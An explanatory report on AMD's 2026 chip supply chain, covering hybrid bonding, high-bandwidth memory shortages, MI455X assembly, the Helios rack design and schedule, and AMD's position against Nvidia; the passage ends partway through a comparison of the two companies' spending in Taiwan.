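TSMC already makes five-reticle packages (about 4,300 square millimetres) on wafers and plans to reach 14 reticles, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. A square module of 14 reticles would be about 110 millimetres wide. Only two would fit in a regular grid on a wafer, compared with 16 on PTI's panel. TSMC is evidently willing to waste that much of a wafer to keep a process it knows well, which suggests it considers the problems with panels serious.

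AMD has been cautious too. Lisa Su didn't answer directly when asked in October whether PTI's panels could be an alternative to TSMC's packaging, according to NDTV's *As AI Pushes Growth Of Semiconductors, Chip Packaging Gets Competitive*. She praised TSMC as a partner and said AMD needed more packaging capacity overall. PTI can't produce in volume before 2027, so AMD has to meet its 2026 demand with wafer-based packages.

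## Stacked chips and high-bandwidth memory

Bridge packages, whether on wafers or panels, help AMD build more server processors. Its accelerators depend on two other technologies, hybrid bonding and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AMD listed among its existing strengths in the May release. TSMC does the bonding, and a few memory makers, mainly in South Korea, supply the HBM.

### How hybrid bonding works

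Stacked chips exchange signals through metal contacts where their surfaces meet. The older way to join the contacts is to melt a tiny bump of solder on each one. Molten solder spreads sideways, so the bumps need space between them. Hybrid bonding instead joins two flat surfaces, copper to copper at the contacts and insulator to insulator everywhere else.

Each surface consists of copper pads set in silicon oxide, a glass-like insulator. The chipmaker first polishes the oxide flat and leaves the copper slightly below it. If the copper is too low, gaps remain between the pads after bonding and can break the connection, according to *Effect of Cu Film Thickness on Cu Bonding Quality and Bonding Mechanism*. The chipmaker then cleans the surface and treats it with plasma, an electrically charged gas, so that the oxide will stick. Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues (2026) warn in *Technical Challenges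 for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* that even a single layer of stray molecules can prevent full contact.

Next, a machine lines up the two sets of pads. Woychik and colleagues tested one with a specified error of less than 200 nanometres. A 200-nanometre error would reduce the overlap by about 4% for pads 4.5 microns wide and by 40% for pads half a micron wide. Soldering tolerates larger errors because the surface tension of the melted bumps pulls a slightly misplaced chip into line.

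The machine then brings the surfaces together at room temperature. The oxide sticks at once through weak attraction between molecules, but the copper pads don't touch yet, so the chips are joined mechanically but not electrically. A thin chip can bend slightly so that its centre touches first and the contact spreads outwards, pushing out the air. If the edges touch first, they trap air and leave a void.

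Finally, an oven strengthens the oxide bond and closes the gap between the pads. Copper expands by about 17 parts in a million per degree, far more than the oxide around it. For a pad one micron deep, heated by 280°C,

rise = 1,000 nm × 0.000017 × 280 ≈ 5 nm.

Two facing pads can therefore close a gap of about 10 nanometres. In practice they rise somewhat more, because the oxide stops them from expanding sideways. Once the pads meet, their atoms mix and they become one piece of copper. The polishing has to be accurate to a few nanometres across the whole chip, or some pads will not touch.

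A chipmaker can bond two whole wafers at once or place individual chips on a wafer. Bonding whole wafers is faster and more accurate, but it joins good chips to bad ones. If 80% of the chips on each wafer work, only 64% of the pairs will. Placing chips individually is slower, but the chipmaker can test them first, and the upper chip can be smaller than the lower one. AMD's products use the second method.

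### How many contacts fit

If contacts form a square grid with a spacing of p microns, then

contacts per square millimetre = (1,000 ÷ p)².

| Method | Spacing | Contacts per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solder bumps, chip to substrate | 130 µm | 59 |
| Solder microbumps | 50 µm | 400 |
| Finer solder microbumps | 36 µm | 770 |
| Hybrid bonding, AMD's first products | 9 µm | 12,300 |
| Hybrid bonding, TSMC in 2025 | 6 µm | 27,800 |
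| Hybrid bonding, TSMC's plan for 2029 | 4.5 µm | 49,400 |

The first two spacings and the 9-micron figure come from Tom's Hardware's *AMD Unveils More Ryzen 3D Packaging and V-Cache Details at Hot Chips*, and the last two come from its *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap*. Chip Scale Review (2022) puts the limit for solder at roughly 36 microns and reports that AMD's method has more than 15 times the density of microbumps. This agrees with the table, where 9 microns gives 16 times as many contacts as 36. The same article reports that the method improves energy efficiency more than threefold.

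Stacked chips exchange fewer signals than they have contacts, partly because many contacts carry power. The number of signals also depends on which way the chips face. In AMD's early products, the front of one chip met the back of the other, so signals passed through vertical copper connections (TSVs) in the lower chip, which take up room among the transistors. Broadcom gets about 1,500 signals per square millimetre from a design of this kind and 14,000 when the two fronts meet. AMD has not given the contact spacing in the MI455X, so the exact gain in its current accelerator is unknown.

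### From stacked cache to accelerators

AMD introduced hybrid bonding to its processors with 3D V-Cache, an extra chip of fast memory on top of a processor chiplet. AMD's Agarwal (2022) describes a chiplet of 81 square millimetres with eight cores and 32 megabytes of cache. The added chip is half that size and holds another 64 megabytes, tripling the total. Pieces of blank silicon beside it support the thinned chiplet and carry heat away from the cores.

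In AMD's tests, a 16-core server processor with the extra cache completed 66% more chip-design checks per hour than one without it. Games ran about 15% faster on average, although one ran no faster. AMD chose work that benefits from a large cache, so these results show the gains in favourable cases.

AMD's 2023 MI300 accelerators used the same TSMC process, SoIC, on a larger scale. Up to eight GPU chiplets sit on four input-output chiplets, and a silicon interposer connects these to eight stacks of HBM, according to TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis*. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI300X GPU and MI300A APUs Launched for AI Era*, AMD said this was much easier because it had already made millions of processors with stacked cache. AMD also reversed the order of the layers, putting the accelerator's compute chiplets on top, closer to the cooler, whereas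 the cache product had its cores at the bottom.

The MI350 series and MI455X accelerators each have eight compute chiplets stacked on two larger base chiplets. ServeTheHome pointed out that Nvidia doesn't stack compute chiplets in its server GPUs, including its newest, Rubin. Stacking gives AMD the usual advantages of small chiplets but makes packaging riskier. If each of the eight bonds succeeds 99% of the time, about 8% of accelerators will have at least one failure. One bad bond can waste a large base chiplet and the good compute chiplets already on it.

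TSMC did the bonding for the stacked cache and the MI300. AMD says only that the MI455X is hybrid-bonded, but TrendForce's *AMD Unveils MI455X Targeting Nvidia Rubin; TSMC 2nm, CoWoS-L Demand Seen Rising* (2026) cites a report that the chip will raise demand for TSMC's SoIC. Investors quoted in the article expected SoIC capacity to reach 15,000–20,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and to double by the end of 2027. All of TSMC's SoIC customers share this capacity.

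### How an HBM stack is built

HBM uses the same kind of memory cell as an ordinary computer's main memory. The memory maker etches holes through each chip, fills them with copper, and grinds the chip down to a few hundredths of a millimetre. It then stacks the chips on a base chip, which handles communication with the processor, and usually joins the layers with small solder bumps. The copper in the holes carries signals and power through the stack.

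The HBM4 generation allows up to 16 memory chips in a stack. Each stack in the MI455X has twelve 3-gigabyte chips, for a total of 36 gigabytes, according to ServeTheHome. A single faulty layer can ruin a stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of being good, 89% of twelve-chip stacks would work, but only 85% of sixteen-chip stacks.

Each HBM4 stack exchanges data with the processor over 2,048 wires, twice as many as in the previous generation, so the stack has to sit beside the processor. In the earlier comparison, one layer of an ordinary substrate carried 50 wires per millimetre of chip edge, and silicon carried 500. Each base chiplet in the MI455X connects to six stacks through 12,288 wires. These need 25 millimetres of edge on silicon, but would need 246 millimetres on one substrate layer, about twice the perimeter of the largest chip a factory can print in one exposure.

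Power is the other reason. Based on the energy figures in the same comparison, moving data at the MI455X's full memory speed would take about 370 watts over a substrate and 56 watts over silicon. Those figures cover only the links, and the memory itself uses more. Very fine wires work well only over a few millimetres, so a customer can't add HBM later in a socket, as they could with ordinary memory. AMD has to obtain the stacks before TSMC can finish the accelerator.

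### Bandwidth from width and speed

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that the memory can deliver each second. It depends on the number of wires and the speed of each:

bandwidth = width in bits × data rate per wire ÷ 8.

The division by 8 converts bits to bytes. Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (2026) gives a rate of about 7.6 gigabits per second for each wire in the MI455X. One stack therefore delivers

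2,048 × 7.6 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,946 gigabytes per second,

or about 1.95 terabytes. That is more than the 1.6 terabytes per second that a Venice processor gets from all 16 of its memory channels. For the whole accelerator,

12 × 1.946 ≈ 23.3 terabytes per second,

which matches AMD's specification. TrendForce repeated a figure of 22.3 from another outlet, which is probably a slip.

| Accelerator | Stacks | Bits per stack | Rate per wire | Bandwidth | Capacity |
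|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 8 | 1,024 | 8.0 Gb/s | 8 TB/s | 288 GB |
| AMD MI455X | 12 | 2,048 | 7.6 Gb/s | 23.3 TB/s | 432 GB |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8 | 2,048 | 10.7 Gb/s | 22 TB/s | 288 GB |

AMD's bandwidth gain over its previous accelerator comes entirely from extra wires, since each wire is slightly slower than before. Nvidia reaches nearly the same bandwidth with fewer, faster stacks. Each AMD accelerator has 50% more memory capacity than Nvidia's but needs 50% more stacks, so a thousand stacks are enough for 125 Rubin GPUs or 83 MI455Xs. Because AMD runs its memory at a lower speed, it may be able to use stacks that are too slow for Nvidia, which would offset some of this disadvantage, though neither company has said so.

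Bandwidth matters because a chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, to produce each piece of text. If each piece requires reading 200 gigabytes of parameters, the MI455X can do this about 116 times a second and the MI355X about 40 times. One reading can serve many users at once, so total output is much higher, but faster arithmetic doesn't help while the chip is waiting for data.

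### How the MI455X comes together

| Step | Company |
|---|---|
| Make the compute, base and input-output chiplets | TSMC |
| Bond four compute chiplets to each base chiplet | TSMC |
| Make and test the HBM stacks | Memory makers |
| Join chiplets and memory by CoWoS-L | TSMC, possibly with some work sent to contractors |

TSMC makes the compute chiplets at 2 nanometres and the rest at 3. Each compute chiplet has 34 processing blocks, of which AMD uses 32, so a chiplet with one or two faulty blocks can still be used. The hybrid bonding comes before the memory is attached, partly because the heat from bonding could damage the memory.

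In the CoWoS-L step, small pieces of silicon connect the two base chiplets to each other, to their memory and to the input-output chiplets. The link between the base chiplets carries about 14 terabytes per second. For many years, AMD had used the older CoWoS-S, which has a single sheet of silicon. ServeTheHome describes the MI455X as AMD's first product with CoWoS-L, so AMD and TSMC are making a very large package by a method new to AMD's designs.

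Poor yield at this step would make a memory shortage worse. TSMC has to place 16 pieces in each package: two base chiplets with their compute chiplets on top, two input-output chiplets and 12 memory stacks. If each is placed correctly 99.5% of the time, about 8% of packages fail. Unless TSMC can recover the memory from the failed packages, AMD has to buy 13 stacks instead of 12 for every accelerator it sells.

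ASE, SPIL and Powertech, the packaging contractors AMD named in May, have no announced role in these steps. ASE may get some of the work. Sources cited by TrendForce expected it to receive some orders for placing chips on wafers while CoWoS-L capacity was tight, though they did not specify whose chips. Contractors may also do some final testing. Even if ASE took over the entire last step, it would still need bonded chiplets from TSMC and HBM from the memory makers.

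### The memory shortage

AMD warned of an industry-wide memory shortage in its February 2026 annual report and listed memory supply among the risks to its plans in its May release. Lisa Su said in Taipei on 6 October that memory was still constrained across the industry, including the HBM in AI servers, Asianet Newsable reported.

The shortage also affects AMD's other products. Each Helios tray needs a terabyte of ordinary memory for its Venice processor, in addition to the HBM in its four accelerators. Dominic Daninger of the server builder Nor-Tech said AMD's processors were easy to get but 32-gigabyte memory modules were not, according to Arab 48's *مبيعات مراكز البيانات تقفز 97% وتدفع نمو إيرادات "إيه إم دي* (2026). More expensive memory also raises PC prices and may reduce demand. Su said in November that AMD was planning for PC shipments to fall by at least 10% in 2027.

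These shortages are connected because memory makers have to divide their factory capacity between HBM and ordinary memory. HBM uses more silicon per gigabyte, so a factory that switches to it makes fewer gigabytes. Making more HBM for accelerators can therefore leave less ordinary memory for the servers around them.

AMD's accounts don't show how much memory supply was limiting its accelerator output. A company with plenty of chiplets but too little memory would build up a stock of unfinished products. AMD's unfinished goods grew by 10% in the first half of 2026, to $5.3 billion, while its quarterly revenue grew slightly faster. That suggests no unusual build-up by June, but the MI455X had not yet launched.

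### Su's trip to South Korea

The day after her visit to Taipei, Su flew to Seoul. She met Kwak Noh-jung, the chief executive of SK Hynix, and Jun Young-hyun, the head of Samsung's chip division, to discuss HBM, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD’s Lisa Su Visits South Korea*. She cut a planned two-day trip to one day, according to 世界新聞網's *結束台灣行程後…AMD執行長蘇姿丰再閃電訪韓 料會面三星晶片總管* (2026). Herald Economy's *AMD 리사 수, 삼성·SK 반도체 수장 연쇄 회동…HBM 동맹 강화* (2026) mentions urgent business in the United States and reports that she emphasised partnerships of three to five years or more.

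Su told reporters that AMD relied heavily on the Korean supply chain and that she was urging memory suppliers to "build faster, as fast as possible", according to CNA's *AMD CEO says continues to explore foundry partnership with Samsung Electronics*. She also said AMD was helping customers use less memory so that it could meet more of the demand for computing. One way to do this is to store a model's parameters in fewer bits. A model with 600 billion parameters takes up about 600 gigabytes at eight bits each, which is too much for one MI455X. At four bits it needs about 300 gigabytes and fits, although it may lose some accuracy. This saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of stacks in each accelerator.

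AMD's best-documented memory agreement is with Samsung. According to The Korea Times' *AMD CEO to visit Korea this week for partnerships* (2026), Samsung has supplied AMD with HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, since 2025. In March 2026 the two companies signed a memorandum of understanding to expand their work on memory for AI. Such a memorandum usually sets out intentions without obliging either side to deliver or buy a fixed amount, although 世界新聞網 called this one a supply agreement. *AMD 리사 수 방한, 삼성·SK 반도체 수장 만난다* (고, 2026) reported that Su and Samsung discussed both HBM3E and HBM4 in October.

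Samsung also hopes the memory relationship will bring it orders to manufacture AMD's processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD seeks 'broader partnership' with Samsung*. The March memorandum covered talks about such orders, and Su said in Seoul that AMD was still exploring them. AMD could use the orders to get higher priority for memory, but it would have to adapt some of its designs to Samsung's manufacturing process.

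AMD's position with the other two HBM makers is less clear. Su and SK Hynix discussed HBM4, but the reports of the trip mention no signed contract. They don't mention Micron, the third maker.

### Why money spent in Taiwan isn't enough

AMD's need for memory is growing faster than its accelerator sales. An MI455X has 50% more memory than an MI355X, so if AMD sells twice as many MI455Xs as it did MI355Xs, it needs three times as much HBM. In November, Su forecast that AMD's total revenue would grow by more than 80% in 2027.

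More capacity in Taiwan wouldn't increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory. If memory makers can supply AMD with 1.2 million stacks in a year, for example, AMD can build at most 100,000 MI455Xs. Raising TSMC's capacity for AMD from 100,000 accelerators to 150,000 wouldn't increase output without more memory. The extra 50,000 accelerators would need another 600,000 stacks, containing 7.2 million memory chips.

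AMD could pay memory makers in advance, as it can with packagers and substrate makers. Its $30.3 billion of purchase commitments in June included components, and some of that may already be for memory. Micron has memory factories in Taiwan, so AMD could spend some of its Taiwan commitment on memory, but it has announced no such plan. A new memory factory takes years to build, and AMD would compete with Nvidia and others for its output.

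The packaging projects AMD announced in May can still be worthwhile during an HBM shortage, because Venice processors use no HBM. AMD can sell them for ordinary servers as long as its customers can find memory modules for them.

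## Assembling the Helios rack

For many years, AMD sold accelerators and server processors as parts, and other companies designed most of the computer around them. With Helios, AMD designs the whole rack, including the trays, cables and coolant connections, and other companies build it. AMD promised in May that customers would begin deploying Helios in the second half of 2026, which is the easiest part of the announcement to check.

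### Why AMD designs whole racks

According to AMD's technical introduction to Helios, earlier AI systems usually consisted of networked servers with eight GPUs each. The largest models now need more memory and computing power than one such server has, so operators spread each model across many accelerators.

One way to split a model across accelerators is to give each one a slice of every layer. Each accelerator computes its part of a layer's result, and they all exchange these parts before starting the next layer. Suppose a model needs 200 exchanges to produce one word. The exchanges add 4 milliseconds per word if each takes 20 microseconds, and 20 milliseconds if each takes 100 microseconds. With a 20-millisecond delay, a user can't get more than 50 words a second, however fast the chips are.

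A larger group of accelerators also wastes less memory on duplicate copies of the model. Suppose a model takes up 2,000 gigabytes and each user's conversation needs another 10. A server with eight MI455X accelerators has 3,456 gigabytes, which is enough for the model and 145 conversations. Nine of these servers, each with its own copy, can hold 1,305 conversations. If the same 72 accelerators share one copy, they can hold about 2,900. Any model that fills a large part of a server would benefit in the same way.

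Sharing one copy works well only if the links between accelerators are very fast. In Helios, each accelerator can send 1.8 terabytes per second to others in the same rack, but only 0.3 to those in other racks. Sending one gigabyte therefore takes about 0.6 milliseconds inside the rack and 3.3 milliseconds outside it, so operators try to keep the most frequent exchanges within one rack.

AMD also had a commercial reason to offer a complete rack. O'Donnell argues in *AMD's Helios rack is finally shipping* that Nvidia had taught customers to expect one and that AMD was at a real disadvantage without it.

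### What a Helios rack contains

Helios uses Open Rack Wide, a standard that Meta developed with the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs. The rack is 1.2 metres wide, twice the width of the group's previous standard, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* (2026). The extra width leaves room for larger trays and their pipes and power connections.

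| Part | Amount per rack |
|---|---|
| Compute trays | 18 |
| MI455X accelerators | 72, four per compute tray |
| Venice processors | 18, one per compute tray |
| High-bandwidth memory | 31 TB |
| Ordinary memory | 18 TB in the configuration ServeTheHome described, up to 36 TB |
| Switch trays | 6, with two switch chips each |
| Network cards to other racks | 144 or 216 |
| Peak arithmetic at 4-bit precision | 2.9 exaflops (2.9 billion billion operations a second) |

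The Venice processors in Helios have 96 cores each, according to ServeTheHome, compared with 256 in the largest model. ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) describes them as high-frequency cores. That suits a processor whose main job is to keep four accelerators supplied with work, because fewer, faster cores can do this better than many slower ones. AMD lists up to 256 cores, so customers may be able to choose a larger model.

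A compute tray weighs 170 pounds (77 kilograms). Its power, coolant and data connections join at the back when a technician pushes it in with 265 pounds of force. Pushing in a switch tray takes 690 pounds of force because it has so many cable contacts. A technician can replace either kind of tray without draining the coolant or shutting down the other 23 trays.

The final hardware was close to the plan AMD had published a year earlier. The largest difference ServeTheHome found was that memory bandwidth was about 21% higher than AMD had first projected.

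### How the accelerators communicate

Every accelerator in the rack connects to all 12 switch chips, with three links to each. That makes 36 links, each carrying 400 gigabits per second in each direction:

36 × 400 ÷ 8 = 1,800 gigabytes per second.

AMD puts each accelerator's bandwidth at 3.6 terabytes per second, counting both directions, or about 260 terabytes per second for the rack. ServeTheHome reports that a message passes through exactly one switch to reach any other accelerator, even one in the same tray. Software can therefore treat all 72 accelerators alike instead of tracking which are neighbours.

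This arrangement also makes the effect of a failure easy to calculate. If a link breaks, an accelerator loses one of its 36 paths, or about 3% of its bandwidth. It loses 8% if a switch chip fails and 17% if a switch tray fails. AMD gives the same figures and says traffic moves to the remaining links automatically. Operators can also divide the rack into isolated groups, so that when an accelerator fails, only the work in its group has to restart from the last saved point.

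The links are copper because optical ones would cost more and use more power. The switch chips are Broadcom's Tomahawk 6. AMD and other companies had developed UALink, a link standard for accelerators, but chips that switch it directly were not ready in time, according to ServeTheHome. AMD instead sends UALink messages over Ethernet, the usual standard for data-centre networks, for which fast switches already existed.

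Wrapping each message in an Ethernet packet adds some data and delay. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (2026) warned that this could slow work that depends heavily on the links. It also reported that versions with direct UALink switching would follow. Starting with Ethernet probably helped AMD keep its schedule, since waiting for new switch chips would have delayed the entire rack.

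A customer can fit two or three of AMD's 800-gigabit network cards per accelerator to carry traffic between racks. With three, the rack can exchange 43 terabytes per second with other racks, counting both directions. Some versions of the tray have slots for other companies' cards.

### Power, cooling and racks per gigawatt

A thick metal bar at the back of the rack, called a busbar, carries power to the trays at 50 volts. ServeTheHome reports that the cooling system has to remove up to 245 kilowatts of heat. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, so the rack draws about that much power. At 50 volts, that is about 4,900 amperes, and the busbar needs liquid cooling.

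Coolant flows through the rack at 385 litres a minute. If it behaves like water, 245 kilowatts would warm it by about 9°C. AMD says liquid removes roughly 89% of the rack's heat and the air in the room takes the rest. The rest is about 27 kilowatts, so the building still needs air cooling.

AMD and its customers measure their agreements in gigawatts instead of racks or chips. The simplest conversion is

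1,000,000 kW ÷ 245 kW ≈ 4,080 racks,

which hold about 294,000 accelerators. The result depends on what the two power figures include. The 245 kilowatts may be only the heat that the liquid removes, in which case the whole rack produces about 275. A gigawatt may also have to cover the site's cooling plant, storage and other equipment. The last row of the table assumes that these add 20%.

| Assumption | Power per rack | Racks per gigawatt | Accelerators |
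|---|---|---|---|
| 245 kW is the rack's total | 245 kW | 4,080 | 294,000 |
| 245 kW is only the liquid-cooled share | 275 kW | 3,630 | 262,000 |
| The same, plus 20% for the rest of the site | 330 kW | 3,030 | 218,000 |

A gigawatt is therefore about 3,000 to 4,100 racks. Customers planned to deploy roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD systems in 2027, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). If all of those systems were Helios racks, server makers would have to finish 25 to 34 racks every day of the year.

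### MI450, MI450X and MI455X

AMD has used several names for the accelerators in these agreements, sometimes in the same document.

| Name | Where AMD uses it | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| MI400 series | July launch | The whole family, including the MI455X and the MI430X, which is for scientific computing and government AI projects |
| MI450 series | Customer agreements and financial filings | The accelerators promised to OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic |
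| MI450X | May announcement on Taiwan | The accelerator in Helios |
| MI455X | July launch and current product pages | The accelerator in Helios |

In its second-quarter results, AMD (2026) announced the launch of the MI455X and a deal with Anthropic for "MI450 Series GPUs" in Helios racks. The MI455X is the only accelerator AMD lists for Helios, so the Anthropic deal must be mainly or entirely for that chip.

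The MI450X in the May announcement is probably the same chip as the MI455X. The Next Platform (2026) had already listed the MI455X as the Helios accelerator in February, so "MI450X" wasn't an early name that AMD later replaced. AMD may have used the two names inconsistently.

### Who builds and sells the racks

AMD develops Helios and licenses the design to customers and their manufacturers. In its August quarterly report, AMD said it supplies certain products for the racks but does not "manufacture or sell the completed Helios rack systems". Its Helios product page, *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*, calls the rack a reference design and "not a product for sale".

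News reports often don't distinguish AMD's chips from other companies' racks. The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*, for example, described Helios as AMD's own line of servers, which would start shipping within months. Lisa Su contributed to this by announcing in July that "Helios is in full production" without making the distinction. Andrew Dieckman, who runs AMD's data-centre GPU business, told ITPro that AMD provides "all the components", although the switch chips come from Broadcom.

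According to an AMD brochure from July, customers can get a rack in three ways. Server makers can build their own versions of the design, large cloud companies can adapt it to their data centres, and others can buy a finished system from one of AMD's partners.

Sanmina, Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec, the manufacturers AMD named in May, help adapt the design for mass production. AIC's mechanical work is difficult because hundreds of contacts and the coolant couplings have to line up in one push, in thousands of racks.

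The racks won't all be identical. HPE's version uses a switch from its Juniper networking business, developed with Broadcom, according to ITPro's *HPE and AMD reveal first Helios offering for cloud service providers*. TechRadar reported that Meta showed a rack in October 2025 that looked similar to Helios but had different networking and drew power from a separate cabinet beside it. Such variations suit customers' buildings, but a manufacturer can't always use one customer's parts to finish another's order.

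Because manufacturers assemble the racks, AMD can sell them accelerators weeks before a rack is complete, and longer before a customer switches it on. Strong accelerator sales therefore show that racks are on the way, but not how many are running.

### Why AMD bought ZT Systems and sold its factories

AMD gained much of its knowledge of rack design by buying ZT Systems, an American company that designed and built servers for large cloud companies. It completed the purchase in March 2025 for $4.4 billion, paying $3.2 billion in cash and most of the rest in AMD shares.

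AMD wanted the designers but not the factories, so it put the factories up for sale as soon as it owned them. Sanmina bought them in October 2025 for $2.4 billion in cash, before adjustments, plus about 1.2 million Sanmina shares. AMD could receive up to $450 million more by 2028 if the business meets certain conditions.

AMD paid much less than $4.4 billion for the design team alone. It recorded $426 million of the purchase as goodwill, the part of a price that exceeds the value of the assets a buyer can identify, and attributed this mainly to ZT's workforce. Most of the remaining value was in the factories AMD later sold and in $1.5 billion of cash that ZT held.

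Keeping the factories would have given AMD more control over quality and over which customers got racks first. But AMD would have been competing with Dell, HPE and other companies that buy its processors, and it would have needed money for parts and unfinished racks. By selling, it probably gave up some control to stay on good terms with those companies. It kept a close link with the factories through a manufacturing agreement with Sanmina that runs for an initial five years.

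### Did AMD meet its deadline?

Doubts about the schedule began before the Taiwan announcement. In February 2026, SemiAnalysis forecast that manufacturing delays would limit Helios to engineering samples and low volumes in the second half of the year. It did not expect mass production, or the first output from AI models in regular use, until the second quarter of 2027.

AMD replied that Helios was on target for the second half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*. HotHardware's *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch* summed up a blunter denial on X as "Total BS" in its headline. The Next Platform was also puzzled by the forecast, because AMD had reported its results only a few weeks earlier without mentioning a delay, and hiding one that large could have got the company into trouble with the US securities regulator.

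| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2026 | AMD repeats that deployments will begin in the second half of the year |
| 23 July | Su announces full production, with shipments due from the end of the third quarter |
| July to September | AMD ships the MI455X in volume |
| By 3 November | Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle have their first racks running |
| October to December | HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro are due to begin shipping |
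| First half of 2027 | Anthropic is due to begin its deployment of up to 2 gigawatts |

AMD met its May target for first systems. Su told analysts in November that the five customers had brought their first racks online quickly and were running their latest models on them, Kovar reported. Meta had announced the week before that its racks were working, according to DonanımHaber. Meta's announcement is useful confirmation because most of the other evidence comes from AMD.

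These were still early systems. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Meta was testing its first racks. A rack can run a new model in tests for weeks before it serves the public. Anthropic also had racks running months before its main deployment was due, so its inclusion on the November list is weak evidence of volume.

Su's statement about shipping "in volume" referred to the MI455X accelerator, not complete racks. She expected Helios deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter, as more server makers began shipping. OpenAI's head of computing strategy, Sachin Katti, said in July that the company would begin deploying Helios "at massive scale" towards the end of the year and speed up through 2027.

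SemiAnalysis was therefore too pessimistic about when customers would first use the racks, unless its forecast covered only models serving the public. Its forecast for mass production is harder to judge. AMD says full production began by July, but that could mean the design is final and the line is running while the factory makes only a few racks a day. The number of racks delivered by early 2027 will be a better test than how either company describes production.

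After the July launch, The Next Web and ABI Research (2026) still gave the dates forecast in February, with engineering samples shipping in the second half of 2026 and mass production beginning in the second quarter of 2027. Their wording is so close to that forecast that they were probably repeating it, so they are not independent evidence of a delay. Other reports commonly put shipments too early. O'Donnell's July headline has the rack "finally shipping", but his article says shipments would begin later in the quarter.

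### How one missing part can hold up a rack

The scarcest part limits the output of racks, just as it does for accelerators. Each rack needs processors, accelerators with a total of 864 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, 12 switch chips, 288 modules of ordinary memory and four large sets of copper cables. If each of the 24 trays has a 99% chance of being ready on time, and delays are independent, only 79% of racks will have all their trays on time.

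A Helios rack can keep working without one of its switch trays, at 17% less bandwidth, and a customer in a hurry might accept a rack with 17 of its 18 compute trays and add the last one later. But a rack can't run without its busbar or its coolant connections, so a shortage of either of these cheap parts can leave 72 expensive accelerators idle.

Switch chips are a particular risk because every rack needs them and AMD relies on Broadcom, a competitor in AI chips, to supply them. A gigawatt of Helios takes 4,080 racks and about 49,000 of these chips.

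The data centre has to be ready too. In its August report, AMD warned that customers might be unable to get enough electricity, space or money, and that construction delays could hold back their orders. Asked about this in November, Su said AMD knew which data centres its accelerators were going to and was planning the land and power for 2027 with its customers. AMD has more reason to do this than it did when it sold separate chips, because an ordinary server can go in almost any data centre, while a Helios rack needs liquid cooling and about a quarter of a megawatt of power.

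## What the investment does for AMD against Nvidia

The Taiwan commitment could well help AMD gain market share against Nvidia, because the added capacity would let AMD ship more chips to large customers that want a second supplier. But Nvidia is so much larger, and is growing so quickly, that AMD can double its sales without gaining any share.

### AMD and Nvidia side by side

AMD's revenue rose 45% to $13.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $8.5 billion from data centres. NVIDIA reported $107.6 billion from data centres, more than twelve times as much, in a quarter that ended a month later. The packaging shares in the table are analysts' estimates from Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027*.

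| | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, latest quarter | $13.4bn | $115.8bn |
| Data-centre revenue | $8.5bn | $107.6bn |
| Data-centre growth over a year | 97% | 110% |
| Revenue forecast, next quarter | About $17bn | About $130bn |
| Growth forecast, next financial year | More than 80% | About 75% |
| Purchase commitments | $30.3bn (June) | $279bn (July), $390bn (October) |
| Share of CoWoS packaging, 2026 | 9% | 53% |
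| Share of CoWoS packaging, 2027 | 20% | 46% |
| Stated spending in Taiwan | Over $10bn, no dates | $100bn a year, rising to $150bn |

AMD lost a little ground to Nvidia over the past year. Its data-centre revenue was 7.9% of Nvidia's in the latest quarter, down from about 8.4% in the same quarter of 2025. Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That is more than twice what AMD earned from all its data-centre products.

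AMD expects to do better in 2027. If it meets its fourth-quarter forecast, its 2026 revenue will be about $52 billion. Growth of 80% in 2027 would raise that to about $94 billion, which is less than Nvidia took in over three months.

AMD's data-centre business should grow faster than the rest of the company. Hargreaves Lansdown reports that it provided 64% of revenue in the third quarter and that AMD expects the share to pass 80% in 2027. That would mean data-centre revenue of at least $75 billion, more than double the 2026 figure. If Nvidia's data-centre revenue grows by 75%, AMD's would rise from about 8% of Nvidia's to about 10%. AMD's share in accelerators alone is almost certainly lower, because its data-centre revenue includes large sales of server processors.

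Relative to revenue, AMD has committed nearly as much to suppliers as Nvidia has. AMD's $30.3 billion of purchase commitments in June equalled 2.6 times its quarterly revenue, and Nvidia's $279 billion in July equalled 2.9 times, though the two companies may not count exactly the same things. Nvidia then added $111 billion in three months, mostly in multi-year memory contracts. That increase was about eleven times AMD's whole Taiwan plan.

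Some of Nvidia's money is going to AMD's suppliers. In November, Nvidia announced new partnerships with SPIL for packaging and Kinsus for substrates, and disclosed agreements with Unimicron and King Yuan Electronics. All four also work with AMD. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, indicated that Nvidia could help suppliers expand with prepayments or other financial support. AMD may therefore have to invest in these companies just to keep its current share of their output.

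### Why the $150 billion and the $10 billion don't compare

Six days after AMD's announcement, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told an audience in Taipei that Nvidia was spending "100, going to 150 billion dollars in Taiwan each year". BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia to spend US$150 billion a year in Taiwan* (2026) described this as a plan to invest, although Huang's word was "spending". He did not say how many years it would continue. He resigned on 12 November, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

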